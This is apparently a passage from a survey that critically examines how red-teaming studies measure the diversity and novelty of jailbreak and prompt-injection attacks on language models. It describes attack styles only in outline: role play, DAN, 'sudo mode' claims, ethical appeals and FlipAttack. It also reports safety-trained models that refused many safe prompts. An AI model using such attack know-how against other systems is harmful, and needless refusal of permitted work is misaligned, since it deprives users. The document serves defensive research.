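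Even then, a large distance may only mean that the text has changed. Suppose that an embedding were simply the average of the embeddings of a text's sentences. A tester puts a one-sentence request into an old template of nine sentences, which all point in one direction, unrelated to the request. The distance between the request and the finished prompt would be:

1 − 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.89

Real embedding models are more complicated, but something similar probably happened in the AutoRed study. Diao and colleagues reported these mean distances between prompts and seeds:

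| Prompt set | Mean distance from seeds |
|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 0.925 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.908 |
| AutoRed-Medium | 0.887 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.882 |
| AutoDAN | 0.783 |
| GCG | 0.776 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.745 |

GPTFuzzer mutates known templates, yet its prompts lie further from their seeds than those in AutoRed-Medium, one of the two free-form sets. The greater distance is more likely to reflect the length of GPTFuzzer's templates than the novelty of its prompts.

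It is also unclear what AutoRed's seeds were. Diao and colleagues measure the distance between each prompt and its corresponding seed, but they designed AutoRed to work without seeds. They can't have used earlier drafts of the same prompts, because both AutoRed sets apparently come from the first round of filtering, before any rewriting. They may have compared AutoRed's prompts with the other methods' seeds. GCG's figure of 0.776 suggests that they did something similar for every method, averaging the distance from seeds in general. GCG only adds a suffix to a request, so the distance between its prompts and their own seeds should be smaller than that. AutoRed's 0.925 would then mean that its questions about satellites and sick dogs differ in topic from standard lists of harmful requests.

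### Distances between changes

Deng and colleagues introduced two further measures in their first study of personas and kept them in the later one. For each successful prompt p with seed s, they subtract one embedding from the other:

change = e(p) − e(s)

Seed distance compares how successful prompts differ from the seed. It is the average straight-line distance between these changes, taken over all pairs of successful prompts. Nearest distance is calculated the same way, but each change is measured from the most similar failed prompt instead of the seed. It is meant to isolate the change that turned a failure into a success.

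Despite their names, neither measures how far a prompt lies from known ones. If every prompt moved a long way from its seed in exactly the same direction, all the changes would be identical and the seed distance would be 0. Deng and colleagues do present both as measures of diversity, but the seed distance has a problem even in that role. Suppose a method ignores its seeds and writes the same prompt p every time. For two seeds s₁ and s₂, the difference between the changes is:

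(e(p) − e(s₁)) − (e(p) − e(s₂)) = e(s₂) − e(s₁)

The prompt cancels out, leaving only the distance between the seeds. For unrelated seeds whose embeddings have length 1, that distance is about 1.41. The nine versions that Deng and colleagues tested on GPT-4o scored between 1.65 and 1.85, so much of each score could come from the variety of the seeds.

The stay-at-home mother persona scored highest, at 1.85, compared with 1.65 for RainbowPlus alone. Deng and colleagues say this persona introduced unique strategies, citing words such as "homemade" and "secretly". But six of the ten terms most typical of its successful prompts refer to the past, including "1920s" and "great depression". This persona, like the historical revisionist, therefore seems to have added new characters and settings to RainbowPlus's existing historical style.

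Generated ordinary-user personas had the highest nearest distance, at 1.11 against 0.92 for RainbowPlus. That is a lead of 21%, though the paper gives it as about 2%. This measure also depends on how often a method fails, because a larger set of failures is more likely to contain one close to any given success.

### A novelty count without a threshold

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used guided search to attack GPT-OSS-20B and reported 47 vulnerabilities, including 12 novel attack patterns. They define novelty in one place as an expert's rating, from 1 to 10, of how undocumented or uncommon a failure is, and in another as distance from the seeds, public benchmarks and known families of attack. They give no formula for the distance and no cut-off for either definition.

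The two definitions can give different results because one is based on the target's failure and the other on the prompt. If an ordinary role play made a model misbehave in a way nobody had reported, the expert would give a high rating but the distance would be small. Readers can't tell which definition was used to get the 12.

The count is more useful for comparing versions of the same search, assuming that Wei and colleagues applied the same rule throughout. Without the requirement for diverse prompts, novel patterns fell from 12 of 47 vulnerabilities to 6 of 39. Without the collected seeds, there were 6 among 28, half as many as in the full version but a similar share. This is weak evidence against the view that known seeds confine a search to known attacks. With so few cases, some of these differences could be due to chance.

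### Asking a model whether a strategy is on a list

In principle, a language model can compare strategies directly. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* to train a model to see through disguised requests. They analysed 13 published jailbreak methods and derived a list of 21 "meta-operations", such as translating a request or embedding it in a fictional scenario. During training, the defending model names the operations it finds in a prompt. Another model compares each one with the list and labels it novel if no listed operation reasonably covers it. The defending model earns a bonus for novel operations, which is supposed to prepare it for uncatalogued attacks.

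The verdict depends on what the judge counts as reasonable. It might accept "role play involving a craftsman" as new, or it might classify the painter and the weaver as two examples of a fictional scenario. The bonus can therefore reward the defending model for giving familiar operations unfamiliar names. Pu and colleagues use a model to check that each operation corresponds to something in the prompt, which should catch invented operations but not renamed ones. They report no comparison between the novelty verdicts and human judgements.

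How they divided the attacks shows how difficult the decision is. They tested the defence on three attacks that the list covers and four from 2025 that they describe as outside it. One of the four, FlipAttack, reverses text, but the list includes reversal. The list also includes adding irrelevant characters, the feature that Pu and colleagues mention when they explain why FlipAttack differs from other methods.

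To give consistent answers, a list test needs a rule for when a new combination of known operations counts as a new attack. If every new combination counts, a search could report hundreds of new attacks without finding a new operation, because 21 operations can form 210 different pairs and 1,330 sets of three. If combinations of known operations never count, most of what Timm and colleagues' leaderboard tests is old by definition.

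An attack made of listed parts can also be new to a defence. When Pu and colleagues tested their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench requests, the three covered attacks succeeded at most 1.0% of the time. The other four succeeded between 2.5% and 6.3% of the time, and FlipAttack had the highest rate. By this measure, FlipAttack was the least familiar of the seven to this defence, although the list suggests that it is old.

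### Sorting attacks into a taxonomy

Researchers can instead sort each attack into a fixed set of categories and call it new if it fits none of them. Whether an attack counts as new then depends on how fine the categories are. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, started from an earlier scheme with three broad types and ten narrower patterns, which grew to four types and 15 patterns after they labelled more recent prompts. Of the five new patterns, only the ethical appeal, which gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, needed a new type.

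Suppose a tester argues that the target has a duty to name the colour of a poisonous berry. This attack would be new under the original scheme but an ordinary ethical appeal under the extended one. It might be new again under a scheme that divided ethical appeals into arguments about children, animals and public health. If a scheme had only one category, only one attack could ever count as new, and if it had a category for every wording, every paraphrase would. The MLCommons taxonomy, with its seventeen leaves, and Pu and colleagues' 21 operations fall between these extremes, and nobody has established the correct number of categories.

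Some labelling procedures can't identify new attacks. In Tava's experiments, a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven descriptions. This is adequate for tracking the mix of known strategies, but the program would have assigned the planet trick to whichever description it most resembled. A taxonomy used to test novelty needs a "none of these" option and a rule for when to choose it. Researchers should also fix the scheme before the search begins and report the number of new attacks at each level, so that readers can see how much the count depends on the level.

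### Whether known defences still work

The last kind of test uses a defence's response to an attack, rather than how the attack looks to a person. If a detector trained on every known strategy except role play fails to recognise role plays, then role play differs from the other strategies in a way that affects that detector.

Hawkins and colleagues carried out this experiment with a collection of about 1,500 jailbreak prompts and 13,700 ordinary ones. Their detector was based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. When they trained and tested it on the same kinds of attack, it missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks, on average over 30 runs. They then removed one kind of attack at a time from the training data and tested the detector on it:

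| Attack left out of training | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Character role play | 4% |
| Telling the target to act as a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming administrator access ("sudo mode") | 0% |
| Asking the target to simulate a jailbreak | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

They conclude that the more an attack's strategy differs from those a detector has seen, the less likely the detector is to catch it. The figures fit, but five categories are little evidence for a general rule, and three of the five are closely related. Superior models, administrator access and simulated jailbreaks are all forms of privilege escalation, so when one was missing, the detector could still learn from the other two.

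Role play was the most common category, so leaving it out also left the detector with the least training data. A control that removed the same number of prompts at random would show how much of the 4% comes from the smaller dataset. Models rather than people categorized most of the prompts, with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some ethical appeals probably remained in the training data under another label. That would make the category seem more familiar than it was.

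A detector may also have learned the vocabulary of jailbreaks instead of their strategies. The most common keywords in the jailbreak prompts included "openai", "chatgpt" and "dan", the name of a famous early jailbreak. A detector that relied on these words would classify a new strategy as familiar if the prompt used them, and might classify an old one as new if it didn't.

Developers can apply the same idea to the target model by training it to refuse the reference set and then repeating the other attacks:

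surviving share = success rate after training / success rate before training

Diao and colleagues' training experiment with AutoRed can be read as a test of novelty, although they ran it for another purpose. After Llama 3 8B was trained to refuse 2,000 AutoRed-Medium prompts, AutoRed-Hard kept only about 0.5% of its original success rate. ReNeLLM kept 43%, falling from 44.6% to 19.4%. Relative to the training prompts, AutoRed-Hard was hardly new, while ReNeLLM was partly new. Embedding distances would have suggested the opposite, because AutoRed's prompts lie much further from each other than ReNeLLM's do.

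The surviving share is more relevant to a developer because it shows whether the existing defence is enough, but it doesn't show why attacks stop working. Llama may have learned to refuse any question that begins with a self-description, in which case the same strategy might work again without the persona. ReNeLLM's decline could also come from a general increase in refusals, so a complete test would include harmless prompts that are equally unusual in form.

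### When new attacks are rare

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false discoveries. Suppose a search finds 1,000 successful attacks, of which 10 use a strategy missing from the reference set. A test catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The share of flagged attacks that are really new is:

9 / (9 + 49.5) = 15%

The test classifies 95% of all attacks correctly, but about 85% of the attacks it flags as new are paraphrases. If 100 of the 1,000 attacks were new, it would flag 90 of them and about 45 paraphrases, so two thirds of the flagged attacks would be new. A paper's count of novel attacks is therefore hard to interpret without the test's error rates and a rough estimate of how common new attacks are.

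Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged attacks would raise the share of real discoveries from 15% to 77% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Often they won't be, since an embedding model and a language model could both mistake an old attack for a new one when it sits inside a long and unusual story. Having people read the 58 or 59 flagged prompts would be safer and wouldn't take long, so an imperfect test can still be useful for choosing which prompts people read.

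Hawkins and colleagues measured error rates that allow a similar calculation. If a tester treated every jailbreak that the detector missed as new, the test would catch 8% of ethical appeals and wrongly flag 1.7% of known attacks. With 10 ethical appeals among 1,000 attacks, fewer than 5% of the flagged prompts would be new. The detector can help compare whole categories, as Hawkins and colleagues did, but is nearly useless for identifying individual new attacks.

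### Estimating what a search has not found

Testers may also want to know how many new strategies they would find if they kept searching. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses a closely related question. It gives the probability that the next attack will use a strategy that hasn't appeared so far:

probability of an unseen strategy ≈ n₁ / N

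Here N is the number of attacks and n₁ is the number of strategies that have appeared exactly once. If 20 strategies appear once each in 500 attacks, the estimate is 20 / 500 = 4%. This is because, if we compare each attack with the other 499, exactly 20 of the 500 use a strategy that none of the others use.

The tester can expect about four of the next 100 attacks to use strategies that the first 500 didn't contain. The number of such strategies is still unknown, because the missing 4% could consist of one fairly common strategy or hundreds of rare ones. The estimate also assumes that the attacks are independent and that the attacker doesn't change. Attacks in Rainbow Teaming aren't independent, because each prompt is derived from earlier ones, and an attacker model changes during training.

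Duplicates can ruin the estimate, as the data from Hawkins and colleagues illustrate. None of the patterns in their labelled prompts occurs exactly once, so the formula gives 0%. But every published count is even, which suggests that they counted each prompt twice, perhaps together with one of the reworded copies that they made to enlarge the dataset. After halving the counts, three patterns occur once among 136 labels, and the estimate rises to about 2%. The 0% was clearly too confident, because two patterns on the researchers' own list, translation and research experiments, had no examples at all. (If reworded copies of the same prompt also ended up in both the training and the test data, the detector's 1.7% miss rate for known attacks would be too low.)

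The estimate applies only to a particular attacker. A model that has learned to write nothing but crime novels might score close to 0% even though dozens of other strategies would work on the same target. The estimate also depends on how finely strategies are labeled, because finer labels produce more strategies that occur only once. If every wording had its own label, the estimate would be 100%.

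Red-teaming papers don't seem to have adopted the Good-Turing estimate, although it requires only a list of labelled attacks. Wei and colleagues come close. They plot cumulative discoveries over 20 hours, and their own search keeps finding vulnerabilities after the others have levelled off. A rising curve suggests that a search isn't finished, but the Good-Turing method would also estimate the probability that the next attack is new.

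### Checking the tests themselves

None of these papers checks its novelty test against attacks that people have already labelled new or old. To build such a dataset, researchers could freeze a reference set at a certain date and collect attacks published afterwards. Experts who don't know each attack's source would then decide whether it uses a strategy missing from the reference set. Attacks that the experts often disagreed about would be unsuitable for validating any test, but the rate of disagreement would be worth publishing.

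The set would also need disguised versions of old attacks. Some should be close paraphrases, while others should put a known strategy in a long new story, apply it to a new goal, or replace the usual jailbreak vocabulary. The researchers would choose each test's threshold using one part of the set and measure the test's errors on the rest. They should report false alarms separately for each kind of disguise, because a distance test might recognize paraphrases but mislabel almost every old strategy in a new story as a new attack.

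It would take about 1,800 old attacks to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point, and public collections could easily supply that many. Measuring a catch rate of 90% to within ten percentage points would take only about 35 new attacks, but these would be much harder to find because experts would have to agree that each one uses a strategy nobody had published before the chosen date.

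## How many reported attacks turn out to be new

Researchers keep publishing jailbreaks and prompt injections that they describe as new. One view is that most of these attacks recombine a limited set of strategies, so a developer who catalogued those strategies could prepare for attacks that nobody has written yet. The other view is that capable attackers, including trained models such as GPT-Red, now find new strategies that a catalogue of past attacks would not cover.

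In the purple example, the painter who spells out the colour one letter per line combines two well-known strategies. Asking about the weather on an invented planet seems more original, though one could argue that it is just another fictional scenario.

### Claims of novelty in 932 papers

The largest count comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected 932 papers from 2023 to April 2026 and used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack on a deployed model. It found 6,366 mentions, many of them for the same attack under different names. GCG, the method that searches for suffixes, had 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN had 11 across 259. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 attack groups.

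Gemini also recorded whether each paper presented an attack as its own contribution, so "novel" in this dataset means that somebody claimed the attack was new. The researchers then checked by hand 76 cases where claims conflicted or seemed suspicious, and withdrew the label in 33. Only five of these were rediscoveries that failed to credit the earlier work, while 15 were names of broad categories, nine were duplicates from a single paper, and four were naming collisions. The corrections therefore mostly reflect errors in the dataset and are little evidence that researchers pass off old attacks as new.

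After the corrections, 1,133 groups kept the label. Iyer and colleagues call this an upper bound because they can't detect a false claim that no other paper in the collection contradicts. For example, an old attack with an entirely new name could easily have kept the label.

### A novelty rate of 18% or 45%

Those 1,133 groups are 45% of all groups, but the paper's headline novelty rate is about 18%. That rate is the 1,173 claims of novelty divided by all 6,366 mentions, so an attack that one paper introduces and 99 others cite counts as one novel mention in 100. The rate therefore depends on how often researchers cite old attacks as well as how often they announce new ones.

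Iyer and colleagues describe the rate as stabilizing at around 18% after a peak of 26.9% in late 2023. In fact it fell to 14.7% and has risen in every period since. The last column here divides the number of claims by the number of papers:

| Period | Papers with attacks | Claims of novelty | Share of mentions | Claims per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 42 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
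| Late 2024 | 120 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| 2026, to 10 April | 259 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

About half of the fall between late 2023 and late 2024 occurred because the average paper mentioned more attacks, 8.1 instead of 6.0. The number of claims per paper has changed little since early 2024, so there is no sign here that researchers are running out of attacks to announce. This doesn't establish that the announced attacks are new.

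The choice of denominator also changes which areas look inventive:

| Category | Claims of novelty | Share of mentions | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 628 | 21.9% | 47% |
| Prompt injection | 148 | 31.4% | 55% |
| Information disclosure | 40 | 39.6% | 48% |
| Manipulation of text generation | 34 | 41.5% | 55% |
| Service disruption | 46 | 34.3% | 45% |
| Methods for generating attacks | 270 | 11.0% | 55% |

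The last column is slightly too high because a few groups contain more than one claim. Iyer and colleagues infer from the 11.0% that work on generating attacks has moved from discovery to refinement, but this category has one of the highest shares when counted by groups. Its share of mentions is low because many papers cite GCG, AutoDAN and a few other famous methods. In their conclusion, they name service disruption as the category with the highest novelty rate, but it ranks third by mentions and last by groups.

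### Whether the taxonomy could reveal a new type

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types, and 161 groups didn't fit. They reviewed these groups by hand and found no new type of attack. Of the 41 described as new, most were umbrella terms, attacks on training, attacks on other kinds of system, or evaluation tools that Gemini had misclassified as attacks.

This seems to support the recombination view, but the taxonomy would probably have fit nearly every attack anyway. The researchers built it around the same papers, then added 106 types that none of the papers mentioned. They also told Gemini to choose the closest type unless none captured how the attack works. Sixty of the types contain ten or more attacks, and the largest, for altered images, contains 126. An attack that works in an unfamiliar way could go unnoticed in a category that large.

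By a stricter count of the same data, a group is new only if it was the first of its type. Only 401 of the types contain any attacks from the papers, so at most 401 of the 2,360 groups that the researchers placed (17%) can be new. The researchers also arranged the types in a coarser grid, in which 19 cells contain at least one type. If only the first attack in a cell counts as new, the share is below 1%. The new share of reported attacks is therefore at most 45%, 17% or 1%, depending on how coarsely the attacks are classified.

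Gemini made 95.2% of the classifications. Human reviewers accepted 92.0% of a sample of 200, but acceptance is a lenient test. When two experts classified 115 attacks independently, they chose the same type only 70.4% of the time. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same type as Gemini for 63.0% of the sample of 200. In a separate check of 13 papers, Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks described in detail, and all nine it missed were lesser-known. New attacks start out little known, so the count may omit some. Iyer and colleagues argue that a paper usually describes its own main attack prominently enough for Gemini to detect it.

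All the papers come from a database run by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models. Promptfoo publishes no criteria for including papers. An independent survey cites 26 attack papers within the database's scope, but only eight of them are in the collection. The taxonomy still includes the techniques from the other 18, because other papers in the collection cite them. Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias towards popular topics would strengthen their finding that some areas are neglected. That argument doesn't apply to the novelty rate, because a database of vulnerabilities may well favour papers that announce one.

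### Known attacks that benchmarks leave out

The grid has four rows for what an attack targets: harmful output, hijacked tools, leaked information or disrupted service. Its six columns are the defences an attack can get around, such as filters or the model's ability to tell trusted from untrusted instructions. Iyer and colleagues used it to audit HarmBench and two benchmarks for prompt injection, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Together the three cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four excluding the cells that HarmBench covers only partially. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no further cells.

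The six cells contain about 80% of the types in the taxonomy, so the benchmarks address the areas that researchers have studied most. But a benchmark can cover a cell without testing every type in it. HarmBench's 18 attack methods fall in four cells that contain 364 types. The uncovered cells also contain published attacks, including one that makes a model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. If an attacker model found a similar attack, a tester who compared it only with HarmBench would think it was new.

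The audit also contains mistakes. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks share no cells, although their table shows InjecAgent and AgentDojo covering the same two. One is the cell for stealing information through planted instructions. It is empty in the taxonomy, and the paper describes such attacks as absent from the literature, but both benchmarks have tested them since 2024. The taxonomy presumably lists them under hijacked tools, but a tester who relied on the grid could have declared one of these attacks new two years after the benchmarks began testing them.

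The grid also shows that attackers' targets changed between late 2023 and early 2026. The share of attack groups aimed at harmful output fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking tools rose from 5% to 16%. Some of the apparent novelty may therefore come from using old strategies on new kinds of system.

### Later attacks as combinations of earlier skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) makes the most direct case that new attacks recombine elements of earlier ones. Its researchers used language models to extract the "skills" in each attack from 32 attack papers published over two years. They compressed these into a dictionary of recurring skills, each with a readable description, and tried to express later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills. They report that this worked well, and worked better as the dictionary covered more of the earlier skills.

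Dictionaries of this kind usually represent each text as a list of numbers and look for a weighted sum:

attack ≈ a₁ × skill₁ + a₂ × skill₂ + … + aₘ × skillₘ

Most of the weights a₁ to aₘ must be zero, so that each attack uses only a few skills. Without that limit, if every text is represented by a list of 1,000 numbers, a dictionary with 1,000 independent entries can reproduce any text exactly, even one that isn't an attack.

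Even with the limit, a good fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a dictionary of 100 skills offers about 75 million sets of five, and one of them may come close to almost any attack. The best fit also can't get worse as the dictionary grows, because added skills can have a weight of zero. Some improvement with coverage is therefore likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Readable descriptions have a similar weakness, since a skill called "places the request in a misleading context" would cover the painter, the eye test and the invented planet.

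The evidence would be more convincing if a dictionary of earlier attack skills explained later attacks much better than it explained harmless prompts of similar length and style. It should also explain later attacks better than a dictionary of the same size built from harmless prompts.

Separate evidence suggests that recombining known techniques is often enough to produce a successful attack. Timm and colleagues randomly combined mostly known building blocks and found universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Invention may therefore matter most against the best-defended models.

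### How people combine techniques

Human attackers combine techniques too. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included extracting a hidden word and eliciting biased answers. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and the researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand.

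Most conversations received several labels. The paper gives no exact share, but the totals for its seven technique families add up to 2,296 across at most 1,254 conversations that used a recognized technique. These conversations therefore averaged at least 1.8 families each, not counting combinations within a family.

It is less clear whether combining techniques helps. Plain requests succeeded 6.4% of the time, while prompts based on DAN, an old jailbreak that mixes several techniques, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (32%). The most successful pair of techniques worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But one of the two, dictating how the answer begins, succeeded 31.1% of the time across all its combinations, so this particular pairing doesn't seem to have raised the success rate.

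The study is good evidence that people routinely mix known techniques, but weak evidence that they rarely invent new ones. Giarrusso and colleagues took their categories from the literature and refined them using these same conversations. If a student had invented a technique, they would have either placed it in an existing category or added a new one, so the finished taxonomy would have covered it either way.

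In 91 successful conversations, GPT-5 identified on average only 22% of the technique families that human labellers had found, and 26% when it had the taxonomy to consult. This task is harder than Gemini's, which was to classify attacks that a paper had already named and described. Still, a model that misses about three quarters of the known technique families in a conversation can't reliably decide whether the attack combines known techniques or contains something new.

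### GPT-Red's claim to a discovery

GPT-Red is OpenAI's main evidence that automated attackers can now do more than repeat known strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that it discovered a style of prompt injection that was "independently novel" at the time. They add in a footnote that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) discovered it concurrently. In its public announcement, OpenAI calls the style a novel class of attack and doesn't mention the other discovery.

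Both statements can be true, since two groups can find the same thing independently. But the announcement credits an early version of GPT-Red without saying when it made the discovery or how anyone checked the literature.

The best evidence for the claim is that existing defences failed. According to the announcement, attacks of this style succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already trained to put trusted instructions first, so by that test the style was new to the defence. It also emerged late in training, after simpler attacks had stopped working, as one would expect if GPT-Red had to search for it. But the attacker started from a language model that was presumably trained on a great deal of text about jailbreaks, so nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that it assembled the style from published ideas.

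The concurrent discovery makes it less likely that the style is a quirk of OpenAI's training environment. But because another team found the style without GPT-Red, the case doesn't establish that a trained attacker can find attacks that other researchers can't. The style also isn't a new category in the grid of Iyer and colleagues, because the columns for instruction priority and untrusted data already cover prompt injections.

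GPT-Red's high success rate doesn't show that its attacks were new either. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from the prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers, but it could have achieved that lead by using known strategies more skilfully.

The claim that GPT-Red's attacks are varied rests mainly on what Wallace and colleagues call "qualitative inspection". They publish eight examples that they describe as random, but at least two use the style that they present as the discovery. Each example also has a different goal, which may make the strategies look more varied than they are.

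In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues went beyond inspecting attacks and tested whether they transfer between models. They trained an early attacker against nine fixed target models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The successful attacks didn't always transfer, so the researchers concluded that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. It had evidently adapted to its targets, but its strategies may not have differed, because two wordings of the same role play can also succeed on different models.

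### Telling recombination from invention

Researchers could test the recombination view by building a dictionary of skills from attacks published before a certain date, fixing the number of skills allowed per attack, and applying it to every attack published afterwards. The share of later attacks that the dictionary can't explain should stay small from year to year if the stock of strategies is limited, and grow if attackers keep inventing new ones. Researchers would also need to check that the dictionary fails on harmless prompts, because a dictionary that can explain any prompt would explain new attacks too.

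An attack that matches a list of known skills may still work for some other reason. Researchers could test this by removing or replacing one skill at a time and running the attack again. Suppose the dictionary describes the invented-planet trick as a fictional scenario plus an innocent question. If the target also names the colour when asked about the weather in an invented city or kingdom, that description is probably right. If only planets work, the description doesn't explain why the trick succeeds, and the trick may be new.

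Independent searches of the same target could give a rough idea of how large the stock is. If one team finds n₁ strategies, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team finds 20 strategies, another finds 15, and 10 are common to both, the estimated total is 30. This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy strategies and miss the difficult ones, especially if they have read the same papers. GPT-Red and Ye's team both found one style of attack, but nobody can do the calculation for them because OpenAI has published only examples of GPT-Red's attacks, not a count of its strategies.

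## Whether varied and new attacks lead to safer models

Developers look for varied and new attacks so they can find failures before someone exploits them and train models to resist attacks that weren't in their training. A single new attack that works helps with the first goal. The second depends on what the model learns from its training. A model trained to refuse the painter and the weaver may also refuse the eye-test claim, or it may have learned only to refuse craftsmen.

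Supporters of free-form generation expect models trained on varied attacks to generalize better. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reported that models trained on its varied attacks also resisted attacks from other models trained with reinforcement learning. The models in the study are now outdated, and attackers trained in similar ways may well use similar strategies.

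### AutoRed's prompts as training data

Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 AutoRed-Medium prompts, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. They added 7,000 ordinary instructions so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Attack success rates, as shares of prompts, changed as follows:

| Test prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 70.37% | 0.37% |
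| ReNeLLM | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| CodeChameleon | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| BeaverTails (plain harmful requests) | 1.57% | 0.14% |

The first row is weak evidence about unseen attacks, because the Medium and Hard prompts share a form and the model may have just learned to refuse that form. The starting rate was also unusually high, because Llama 3 8B was one of the six small models whose failures determined the scores, so the researchers had in effect selected prompts that worked on it.

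ReNeLLM's prompts look quite different, so the drop from 891 to 387 successes among 2,000 prompts is better evidence that the training generalized. On CodeChameleon, successes rose from 21 to 30 among 820 prompts, which could be chance. Llama 3 8B already resisted nearly all of these prompts, so any benefit would have been hard to detect.

Even the ReNeLLM result doesn't show that free-form prompts are better training data than templates. To show that, Diao and colleagues would have needed to train a second copy of Llama 3 8B on 2,000 template-based prompts, with the same kind of refusals and the same ordinary instructions. If ReNeLLM's success rate against that copy had also fallen to about 19%, the free-form prompts would have had no advantage over the templates.

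The only check for side effects was MT-Bench, a test of general ability, on which the score fell from 7.2 to 7.0. MT-Bench doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless questions. The training may have taught it to refuse them, because the Medium set includes the dog owner's question about home remedies.

### Changing only the training attacks

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison in *CHASE*. They trained an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests without giving it any templates or strategies, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse about 800 of the successful rewrites. They trained a second copy the same way on attacks from PAIR, the older refinement method. Across five attack methods, the average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2% for the copy trained on the new rewrites and by 28.6% for the copy trained on PAIR's attacks.

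The second copy did worse even though PAIR was one of the five test methods, which should have favoured it. This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters, but much weaker evidence that variety does, because the researchers didn't compare the diversity of the two sets. They report that their attacker converged on fictional framings, the kind of narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw. They point to a 2023 survey by Liu, Deng and colleagues in which 98% of jailbreak prompts collected from real use relied on some form of pretending. The first copy may have done better because its attacker concentrated on the most common strategy. The experiment also didn't test free-form attacks against templates, since PAIR too has a language model write its prompts.

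The training made the model considerably less helpful. It answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts designed to look suspicious, and 8% of those about harmless violence in games and stories, though it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. Its MT-Bench score dropped from 7.42 to 5.50.

A less capable model also gets a lower StrongREJECT score, because its harmful answers are less specific and convincing. When PAIR attacked the first copy with JailbreakBench requests, the copy refused 11% of the time, the same as before training, but its score fell from 0.705 to 0.565. The whole improvement therefore came from worse answers.

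Two other results suggest that a varied set of attacks may not be necessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the model components that relate different parts of a text. When the defence was trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes together, the model rejected 96.6% of attacks. It rejected 96.4% after training on plain harmful requests alone, and slightly more than 96.6% after training on either kind of jailbreak alone. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for variety to help. A defence that learns to recognize the harmful request inside an attack may also struggle with free-form prompts like AutoRed's, which often contain no openly harmful request.

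The 2026 *SoK* on robustness against jailbreaks reports that fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench, a fixed public benchmark, reduced attack success by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new dataset. The benefit of training on fixed examples therefore carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but resisting an unfamiliar attack strategy could be harder.

### GPT-5.6 and the attacks from GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried adversarial training on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 using attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker they had trained through self-play. They report that GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injections better than earlier OpenAI models in every test. In the table, robustness is the average rate at which the model withstood the attacks.

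| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a domain withheld from training | GPT-Red | Robustness between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks in the scenarios of a 2025 competition | GPT-Red, with access to the target | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | An attacker model specialized in this style | Robustness of 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
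| Original attacks from the 2025 competition | People | No real successes; the grader wrongly counted one |

For the first test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything from agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. This is a demanding test of whether GPT-5.6 can resist GPT-Red's stronger attacks and apply its training in new settings. But GPT-Red generated both the training and test attacks, so the test may not have included any unfamiliar strategies.

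The gap between the first two rows probably reflects how the researchers chose the attacks. The first test includes attacks that had already proved unusually successful, while in the second GPT-Red had to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%.

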